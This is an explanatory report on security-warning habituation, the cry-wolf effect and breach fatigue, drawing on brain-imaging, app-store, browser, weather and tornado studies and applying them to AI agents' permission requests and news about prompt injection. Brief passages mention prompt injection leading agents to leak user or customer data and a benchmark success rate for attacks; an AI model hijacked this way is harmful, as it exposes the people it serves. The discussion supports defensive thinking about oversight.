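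Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for habituation directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The team also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. It held people's attention better than an ordinary warning, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

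A single session can't show whether attention comes back after a rest. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people from a US university on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker counted their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot). Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with 100 pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, sometimes with an added symbol or a red background, sometimes jiggling or zooming as they appeared. Some of the software pictures were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness, because a tired person would look less carefully at new pictures too.

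The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Within a day, it fell by about 0.25 each time a warning was repeated, or about 0.76 over three repetitions. People regained about 0.37 overnight, roughly half of what they had lost, so they began each day a little less attentive than the day before. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly but didn't recover any faster overnight.

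These warnings were only pictures, so participants couldn't be harmed by ignoring one or learn that it was false. The cry-wolf effect therefore can't explain the decline. But the 15 participants viewed 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, which is very different from ordinary computer use, and looking less at a warning doesn't necessarily mean disobeying it.

### Three weeks of app warnings

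Vance and colleagues' second experiment measured whether people obeyed warnings. They set up an app store for Android phones, told students that it had nothing to do with the research team, and asked them to install and rank three of ten apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but others were dangerous, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to a credit card. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, and the instructions said they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Refusing was easy because they could pick another app from the list.

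The researchers analysed data from 102 students, who saw 7,248 warnings in all. About a third of the warnings involved a risky permission. The table shows the share of risky apps that the students refused.

| Appearance of the warning | Students | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 47 | 87% | 76% |

Each warning reduced the odds of refusal only slightly. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, a student who saw the unchanging design started with odds of about 8 to 1 of refusing a risky app, and each warning multiplied those odds by about 0.973. The average student saw 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 over 15 days. After 71 warnings, the model gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, or a 54% chance of refusing, close to the 55% the researchers observed.

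The experiment can also help separate habituation from the cry-wolf effect. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and had some reason to stop believing the next one. This was equally true of both groups, and the researchers assigned students to them at random. Refusals fell by 32 percentage points when the warning always looked the same and by 11 when its appearance changed. Changing the appearance therefore prevented about two thirds of the decline without giving students a better reason to believe the warning. The remaining 11 points could be leftover habituation, lost trust or boredom with the task.

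The students still cared about the dangers. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at an average of 6.03 on a scale of 1 to 7, so they didn't need a campaign to persuade them that apps can be dangerous.

Rest helped here too. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app roughly doubled, though with a wide margin of error. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the warnings worked, because another 32 students had dropped out within the first seven days, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

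People can also become habituated to a security warning they have hardly seen if it resembles notifications they see often. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This happens unconsciously, so it can affect even someone who knows the difference between a security warning and a meeting reminder. Making the warning look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss it, reduced the effect.

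### What 25 million browser warnings showed

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested whether ordinary users ignored nearly every warning, as many security specialists then believed. They used telemetry, the usage data that browsers collect from people who agree to share it, to record how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013.

Both browsers showed two kinds of warning. The first, for sites known to spread malware or steal passwords, was almost always right. The second, an SSL warning, appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. That can mean someone is intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just made a mistake with the site's certificate. An earlier study had found such mistakes at 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites.

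| Warning | False alarms | Share of warnings people clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing, both browsers | Very rare | 9 to 23% |
| SSL, Firefox | Common | 33% |
| SSL, Chrome | Common | 70% |

Most people heeded the malware, phishing and SSL warnings in both browsers, except for Chrome's SSL warning. They also heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were accurate, more often than the SSL warnings, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But false alarms can't explain why people clicked through Chrome's SSL warning twice as often as Firefox's, because certificate mistakes cause false alarms in both browsers.

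Part of that gap comes from how often each browser repeated its warning. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour counts as ignoring one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let people past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal. People would probably have been careful on those sites, and leaving them out of Chrome's figures could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

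Repetition may explain some of the rest. Chrome users saw the same warning about the same site repeatedly, and Akhawe and Felt thought this could have made them pay less attention to each one. The differences between error types fit this idea. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer, which a site typically triggers on every visit, but only 57% of warnings about an expired certificate, which can appear suddenly on a site that used to work. Users who continued also decided quickly, 47% of them within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds.

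The warnings' appearance evidently mattered a good deal, although Akhawe and Felt doubted it was the main reason for the gap between the browsers. When Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. This improvement required no change in the number of threats or false alarms.

Telemetry is good evidence of what people do, but it can't replace an experiment. The click-through rates pool millions of warnings, so they don't show how one person's response changes from the first warning to the fiftieth. Clicking through a warning also doesn't prove inattention, since someone who knows a colleague's test server has a faulty certificate has good reason to continue.

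### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the classic experiments on false alarms and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned participants in three stages that a shock was coming. In one version, they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz studied fear and protective behaviour separately, a useful distinction because a person can stop fearing a threat and still take the precaution. His other experiments varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restored the warning's credibility.

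Breznitz's participants always knew whether an alarm had been false because they would have felt the shock, but an AI agent may have leaked data without its user noticing.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding more often when more of the alarms were true.

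Matching is a poor strategy if ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 75% of them. The person correctly answers 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56% of all alarms, and correctly ignores 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, so they are right about 62% of the time. Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. In the simple audience model, people stop responding abruptly. Real people seem to become less consistent as they lose trust, and probably still respond to some alarms long after people in the model would have stopped.

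### How large is the cry-wolf effect?

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn measured the cry wolf effect in an experiment reported in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, and in their 2015 paper, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. They recruited 388 psychology students and analysed data from 354. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 simulated nights whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If the student didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty.

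Salting is therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing is at least 20% (0.20 × $5,000 = $1,000). A computerized aid advised the students, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. The most cautious version advised salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, and the least cautious only when it was at least 40%. Half of the groups with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. Every condition had 18 freezing nights.

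| Aid advises salting at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

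The trust scale runs from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice only as often as a control group that never saw it.

The first two rows show the cry-wolf effect. When the aid became too cautious, it issued nine more false alarms and the rate rose from 64% to 68%. Averaged over students with and without probabilities, trust fell from 2.63 to 2.33 and compliance from 1.16 to 1.05. Trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ, and compliance by about half. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate.

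Cutting false alarms below 64% helped much less. Among students who saw only advice, those with the 30% version didn't trust or follow it significantly more than those with the 20% version. With the 40% version, compliance disappeared, probably because the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. People who issue fewer warnings to protect their credibility can still lose it if they fail to warn of a real danger.

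Adding the probability worked better. With the 20% version, students who saw only the advice made decisions with an expected cost of $1,050 a night, compared with $991 for those who also saw the probability. Perfect use of the advice would have cost $920, so the probability closed about 45% of the gap. It also raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust rose too, though that difference could be due to chance. The probability probably helped because people who read "30% chance of freezing" are less likely to feel deceived by a mild night than people told only to salt the roads. In other laboratory experiments, the cry-wolf effect also shrank dramatically when people could check whether an alarm was valid.

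First impressions also seem to matter. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, the aid was wrong on almost 60% of the nights when it advised salting, and students stopped following it after only three nights on average. In another comparison, students who received inaccurate forecasts first didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

All of these figures come from students playing for small cash prizes. More than half of the warnings were false in every condition, so the experiment provides little evidence about warnings that are nearly always true. Ignoring the most cautious aid was partly sensible, because it recommended salting on nights when the expected loss was lower than the cost of salting. Lower compliance with that aid therefore doesn't by itself show worse judgment, although the students' decisions did get slightly worse.

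### Permission requests from AI agents

A coding agent that asks before running each command puts its user in much the same position as the students with the app store. The requests look alike, most are harmless, and a few could do serious damage. The AI Now Institute expects hurried developers to suffer from "prompt fatigue" and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But its experiment tested an attack on the agents and didn't measure how developers respond to requests.

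Experiments on other warnings make the concern credible. The students saw about 71 permission warnings over three weeks, and a busy coding agent could ask for permission that many times in a day, leaving less time for attention to recover. If habituation spreads as *The Fog of Warnings* describes, approving dozens of requests to read a file could also make a developer less careful about a request to delete one. Each harmless request also gives the developer another reason to expect the next one to be harmless, so the cry-wolf effect probably adds to the habituation.

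Technical skill may not help much. Akhawe and Felt found that people using test versions of the browsers, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through SSL warnings more often than others. In Firefox, the click-through rate was 43% for the earliest test version and 32% for the more stable beta. Those users may have been better at recognizing false alarms or more willing to take risks, and the telemetry can't show which.

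Vendors could easily misread their own approval data. If users approve 95% of an agent's requests, it may be because 95% of them are safe. An approval rate that rises with experience is also ambiguous, because experienced users might give the agent better instructions and so receive safer requests. Vance and colleagues avoided this problem by adding risky permissions that every student knew to refuse. A vendor could similarly insert a few dangerous but fake requests, which the software would never carry out, and see whether people catch fewer of them after a month of use. In the same experiment, it could also test warnings whose design changes and a version that asks only about risky actions.

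Asking less often seems the most promising of these, because it reduces both the repetition and the share of requests that turn out to be harmless. A changing design slows habituation but interrupts the developer just as often, and students who saw one were still installing about a quarter of the risky apps after three weeks. LeClerc's 40% condition suggests that requests can be cut too far, since a filter that misses real threats loses people's trust and leaves them unprotected.

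### How far the results apply to news

News about prompt injection is less like these warnings than permission requests are. A browser warning blocks the page until the user responds, and a permission request stops the agent's work, but a tired reader can skip a headline. Articles also appear days or weeks apart and differ in their wording, pictures and the product they describe. In the scanner, people regained about half their lost attention overnight, and varied warnings kept attention better than identical ones. Strict habituation is therefore probably a much smaller problem for news than for permission requests, although nobody in these experiments had a break as long as the typical gap between major stories.

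The cry-wolf effect is harder to dismiss, because readers who haven't been harmed themselves may count nearly every true story as a false alarm. LeClerc and Joslyn never tested a false-alarm rate close to 100%, so we can't assume the moderate effect they found applies to these readers. If people match their responses to how reliable an alarm seems, these readers would hardly respond at all.

The biggest difference is that people in the experiments could act on the warnings by refusing an app, leaving a website or salting a road, and the researchers measured how many did. Many articles about prompt injection offer no comparable choice. If readers take no action after the tenth such article, they may be tired of warnings or there may have been nothing for them to do, and their behaviour looks the same either way. The experiments apply best to stories with an easy, specific remedy, such as turning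 off "Act without asking" in Claude for Chrome.

Journalists could also apply LeClerc's most useful result by giving the probability along with the advice. Benchmarks provide a roughly similar figure, such as the 2% chance that an attacker gets past Opus 5 within 15 attempts. But that is the chance of success once someone attacks, and a reader deciding whether to change a setting also needs to know how often people attack.

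## Surveys and behaviour after repeated bad news

Outside the laboratory, people hear about dangers from news stories, letters and sirens, usually with long gaps between warnings. Researchers studying whether people tire of these warnings have often had to ask them, and what people say they did or will do can differ a lot from what they actually do.

### Who acted on the news about Heartbleed

About two weeks after the Heartbleed disclosure in April 2014, pollsters telephoned 1,501 American adults for Pew Research Center's *Main Findings* (2014). Of all the internet users surveyed, 64% had heard of the flaw, 39% said they had changed passwords or closed accounts because of it, and 29% believed it had put their personal information at risk. Among those who had heard of it, 61% said they had taken these steps and 45% believed their information had been put at risk.

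More people took precautions against Heartbleed than felt at risk from it. At least a quarter of those who acted must not have believed that it had endangered their own information. People can therefore worry less without taking fewer precautions, as Breznitz also argued from his experiments.

Among college-educated users, 48% acted, compared with 31% of those with a high school education or less. This may be mostly because more of them had heard the news. About 77% of college-educated adults knew of Heartbleed, so about 62% of those who knew acted (48 out of 77), almost the same as the 61% for everyone who had heard of it. For this flaw, reaching people seems to have been a bigger problem than persuading them. Alarm fatigue cannot explain inaction among people who had not heard of the flaw, and only 19% of adults had heard "a lot" about it, compared with 46% for the tensions between Russia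 and Ukraine.

Browsing records suggest that awareness is often even lower. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2021), in *What breach?*, found that only 16% of their participants visited any web page about six widely publicized security incidents. Few read about an incident even when it had probably affected them. Browsing records don't cover television or conversation, so awareness was probably higher than 16%. Participants took more action after severe incidents and after reading articles that discussed an incident constructively, though people who already planned to act may have looked for that kind of article.

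### What people do after a data breach

Data breaches are a better test of repeated bad news than a single flaw, because companies keep sending notices about them. In 2016, RAND's *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* reported that 26% of respondents recalled receiving a notice in the previous 12 months. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* put the figure at 80% of 1,040 consumers, with nearly 40% having received three to five notices. The surveys probably differed in their samples and wording, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

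People do much less about these breaches than they say they will. The table compares statements with recorded behaviour, including the Heartbleed poll.

| Study | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | People aware of Heartbleed who said they had changed a password or closed an account | 61% |
| Zou and colleagues | People told of a breach who said they intended to change the password | 63% |
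| Zou and colleagues | People who said in a later survey that they had changed it | 27% |
| Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020 | People with an account on a breached site whose recorded password changed | 33% |
| Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020 | The same people, counting only changes within three months | 13% |

*(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) recorded what people did after sites announced breaches. Software on the home computers of 249 volunteers logged every password they typed into a website in 2017 and 2018, in a scrambled form that still showed when a password changed. Of these volunteers, 63 had accounts on at least one of nine sites that announced breaches. Twenty-one of the 63 (33%) changed a password on the site afterwards, eight of them within three months. Some of the later changes were probably routine, so 33% may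 overstate the response.

Yahoo had announced that its breach affected every account, yet 31 of the 49 Yahoo users in the group kept their old password. The 21 people who changed a password on a breached site had an average of 30 other accounts with similar passwords. Only 14 of them changed any of those similar passwords within a month, and those 14 changed an average of four.

Many people may not have known about the breaches, so none of this shows that people were tired of them. In July and August 2022, Zou, Le and colleagues showed each of 1,386 people a real breach linked to their email address (*Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, 2024). Only 7% already knew that the breach had affected them, and 82% were sure they hadn't known.

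Zou and colleagues advised all participants to change their passwords. They randomly assigned some to also read about the harm a stolen password can cause, some to get instructions for changing it, and some to get both. In the follow-up survey, 31% of those who got both said they had changed their password, compared with 23% of those who got only the advice. This modest gain could be due to chance, since the differences across all four groups were not statistically significant.

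The same experiment offers the most direct test of breach fatigue. About 57% of participants knew that earlier breaches had exposed their information. If repeated bad news makes people give up, this group should have been less likely to change their passwords. After adjusting for attitudes to security and other differences, their odds of doing so were only 5% lower than those of people who knew of no earlier breach, with a margin of error from 36% lower to 43% higher. The experiment found no sign of fatigue but could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also reported only whether they knew of earlier breaches, not how many, so the results can't show whether people respond differently to a second breach than to a tenth.

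The odds that people changed the password fell by about 10% for each additional year since the breach. Zou and colleagues suggest that people take years without visible harm as a sign that they needn't do anything, although a criminal can still use an old password. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, but it can follow a single alarm and a long silence. People may also have stopped caring about the accounts involved in older breaches.

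Ignoring the advice was often reasonable. Of the participants who had an account on the breached site, 87% logged in once a year or less, and about three quarters of participants rated the account unimportant. Changing the password on a forgotten game account protects very little unless the old password is also used for a more valuable account. Only 12% knew they had used the password elsewhere, but another 44% weren't sure, and those people had more reason to act than they may have realized.

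Offering an easy remedy along with the bad news seems to help. RAND found that 62% of respondents accepted free credit monitoring after a breach. Only 11% stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with how it had responded. If a vendor keeps nearly nine tenths of its affected customers, publicity puts it under less pressure from them than the headlines suggest.

### Is "breach fatigue" real?

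Much of the evidence for breach fatigue comes from what people say about breaches, or from their no longer talking about them. In All About Cookies' *Data Breaches Are on the Rise*, a consumer website's own poll, half the respondents felt "desensitized" to having their data exposed, and 46% still checked whether they were affected when they heard of a breach. Without an earlier poll of the same people, we can't tell whether 46% is a decline. But respondents to the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey said the constant stream of breach notices made them anxious, afraid and frustrated, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Don’t Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026).

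Academics looked for fatigue after the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed data on 21.5 million people. One of them, Chen, told Iowa State University (2018) that people are "not motivated to take any corrective or protective action" when a breach happens. According to Zorabedian (2019), writing for IBM, which sells security services, the researchers followed social media and found that discussion of the breach had almost stopped after two months. They interpreted this as acceptance, apathy and the beginning of fatigue.

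Silence after two months is weak evidence of any of these, because people stop discussing most news within weeks, whether or not they have acted on it. The study also followed the reaction to only one breach, and detecting fatigue would require showing that people reacted less to a later breach than to an earlier one of similar severity. *Dispelling the Dangerous Myth of Data Breach Fatigue*, an opinion piece in Security Magazine, calls the idea largely a myth. That is also hard to defend on this evidence, since the experiment by Zou and colleagues does not rule out a moderate effect.

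### What 40 interviews can show

The term "security fatigue" became widely known in October 2016, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicized a study by its own staff. The researchers interviewed 40 people about their online lives without asking about fatigue, yet more than half alluded to it, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *NIST study*. NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* quotes one participant who said people grow tired of being "bombarded" with things to watch out for.

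The finding is more convincing because people raised the subject unprompted. They also gave reasons for inaction that a questionnaire might have missed. Some didn't think they were important enough for anyone to attack. Some thought security was the job of their bank or online shop, and others asked how they could protect their data when large organizations couldn't.

However, 40 interviews can't establish how common such feelings are. Even if NIST had chosen the 40 people at random from all American computer users, a result of about half would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way. It actually interviewed people from the Washington area and central Pennsylvania in early 2011, according to *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016). That was before Heartbleed and most of the famous breaches.

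The study also didn't observe anyone's behaviour or compare people who had received many warnings with people who had received few. NIST says that fatigue leads to reckless behaviour, but the interviews can't show whether the fatigue came first. Someone who has never bothered with security might describe that to an interviewer as weariness.

Many of the complaints were about passwords, PINs and being locked out of accounts, not about news. The researchers attributed the weariness to too many decisions. They recommended giving users fewer security decisions, making the right choice easy and keeping the choices consistent, none of which requires publishing fewer warnings.

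### Tornado warnings and the people who ignore them

Meteorologists have worried about false alarms for decades and, unlike the security field, have an official count of which warnings came true. The US National Weather Service calculates a false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings with no confirmed tornado, which is about three quarters.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 onwards in areas with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for how frequent and strong the tornadoes were and how early the warnings came, they found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. Casualties are a better measure than survey answers, which people can exaggerate to please an interviewer. They are only indirect evidence about behaviour, though, since the study didn't observe whether victims had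 ignored a warning, and the areas may have differed in other ways.

After the deadly 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service found that the apparent frequency of siren activations had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This seemed to confirm the earlier result. The finding is plausible, but it rests partly on how people explained their behaviour after a disaster.

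Later surveys asked people what they had done after a warning, with conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a severe storm. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states.

| Study | Measure | Relation to protective action |
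|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Official false-alarm ratio in the county | Less action where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | How common people thought false alarms were | No significant relation |
| Lim and colleagues | Official false-alarm ratio in the county | No significant relation |
| Lim and colleagues | Number of warnings in the county over five years | No significant relation |
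| Lim and colleagues | How common people thought false alarms were | Slightly more action among those who thought them common |

In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, each 10-percentage-point increase in the official false alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. They believed this was the first direct statistical evidence of such a link and urged considerable caution until others had confirmed it. Lim and colleagues later failed to confirm it, but their participants' counties had similarly high ratios, which left little chance of detecting a small effect. The average ratio in those counties was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false.

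The number of warnings is these studies' closest measure of repetition, and it made no detectable difference. But the average county had only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, or one every five months. That is far less often than a browser or a coding agent interrupts its user, and probably closer to how often a casual reader notices a major story about AI agents.

Oddly, people who thought false alarms were common took slightly more action. Their belief may have been a result of taking action rather than a cause of it, since someone who goes to the cellar at every warning has more occasions to notice that no tornado came.

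### Why people don't notice most false alarms

Participants in Lim and colleagues' survey thought on average that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false, less than half the official figure. Their guesses also didn't correlate with the official ratio in their own county, so people in counties with more accurate warnings didn't know it. Trainor and colleagues found much the same. In their survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the areas.

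This is partly because people don't share the Weather Service's definition. Suppose a county gets eight warnings and one tornado, at the far end of the county. The official false alarm ratio is 7 out of 8, or 88%. A resident who saw no tornado might count all eight warnings as false. Another might count only two, because the other six brought winds that knocked down trees. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 35% described a warning issued without good reason. About 7% meant a siren test or malfunction, and 2% didn't think tornado false alarms existed.

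Nobody tells the public when a warning turns out to be false, so people judge for themselves. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer than others did. This suggests that a trusted source can be wrong quite often before its audience counts the errors against it.

In surveys by Lim and colleagues, participants said they felt relief and gratitude when a tornado warning turned out to be a false alarm, and no more anger than during the warning itself. About 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% expected to second-guess it. These are people's predictions about their own behaviour, which can be far from what they later do, as the password study showed.

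The tornado surveys suggest that people miscount false alarms, although the simple audience model assumes that they count correctly. This makes it harder to predict when users would stop listening to news about prompt injection. Laboratory volunteers did lose trust as false alarms became more common, but they saw the result of each warning immediately, which readers of such news seldom do.

### Why growing use of agents doesn't prove fatigue

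The AI Now Institute wants agents kept out of critical infrastructure. It also recommends against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the user's own machine. This would rule out most uses of coding agents and much of what people want from an AI browser that can act in their accounts.

People who keep using agents after reading such warnings may have taken them seriously and decided that the benefit was worth the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent saves a developer $10,000 worth of work a year, and that she sees a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost her $100,000. Her expected loss is $1,000 a year. If she reads and believes ten alarming articles and raises her estimate to 5%, her expected loss rises to $5,000, but she still expects to come out $5,000 ahead by keeping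 the agent. A count of users would include both her and a colleague who ignored all ten articles, so it wouldn't show which of them had listened.

The difference could appear in how she uses the agent. If running it on a separate machine costs her $500 a year and cuts the chance of an attack back to 1%, she saves $3,500 on average after paying for the machine. At her original estimate of 1%, even a perfect precaution would have saved her only $1,000 on average, so she would have had much less reason to look for one. A survey of whether people use agents would miss this change, but questions about their permissions and settings might reveal it.

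Another problem with adoption figures is that a total of installs, like the one Cline celebrated, can't fall even if half the users leave. Use could also grow because agents have become more capable or more resistant to attack, even while the warnings put some people off. Finding out how many requires knowing how fast use would have grown without the warnings. One way is to randomly assign users to see different numbers of articles and record what they do, preferably after giving them a specific setting to change. A survey that only asked whether they were worried would be much less useful, because many people in the password study intended to act and didn't.

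Accepting the risk can be sensible for the user but bad for others. If the developer's agent leaks her customers' data, the customers bear much of the harm, and they may never have read about the danger or agreed to it. Her decision to keep using the agent therefore doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, any more than it shows that she is tired of warnings.

### Cynicism among security professionals

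Security staff hear far more of this news than the public does and must act on some of it. At a London trade show in June 2026, the security software company Filigran surveyed 168 cybersecurity leaders. Of these, 26% named false positives and low-priority alerts as the biggest waste of their team's time, and another 25% named checking whether risks were real (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*).

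These answers show that sorting alerts takes time, which is closer to report overload. Despite the headline, they don't measure alarm fatigue, because a team can resent every false positive and still investigate each one as carefully as before. To detect fatigue, Filigran would have had to check whether teams that received more alerts missed more of the real ones.

AI-powered attacks were a top concern for 41% of the leaders, about twice the share for any other threat reported, and 32% said AI was what their board asked about most. These answers are some evidence that professionals haven't become numb to the subject, though attacks by people using AI are a different danger from weaknesses in a company's own agents. The answers also fit what security managers told Tenable about questions from executives.

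In Filigran's survey of trade show visitors, only 19% completely trusted threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) as a guide to what to fix first, and 21% said the volume often produced more noise than clarity. Filigran sells software for managing threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in these answers. Visitors who agree to fill in a vendor's survey may also not be typical of the profession.

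Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* describes a different reaction. When AI companies publish reports on how attackers have misused their models, some practitioners study them and others dismiss them as marketing. Forrester thinks the cynics miss useful information, because much of what attackers do with the models is visible only to the AI companies. It admits that the reports are also marketing, because they are meant to show that the company detected and stopped the attack.

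Forrester gives no figures for how many practitioners react this way, and it sells advice to the same security teams it wants to take the reports more seriously. If Forrester is right, the problem is distrust, which differs somewhat from alarm fatigue because a person can distrust a company's first report simply because the company profits from it, without having seen earlier warnings or false ones. Publishing less often wouldn't remove that distrust, but including details that outsiders can check might. A security team could then use the report even if it still doubted the company's motives.
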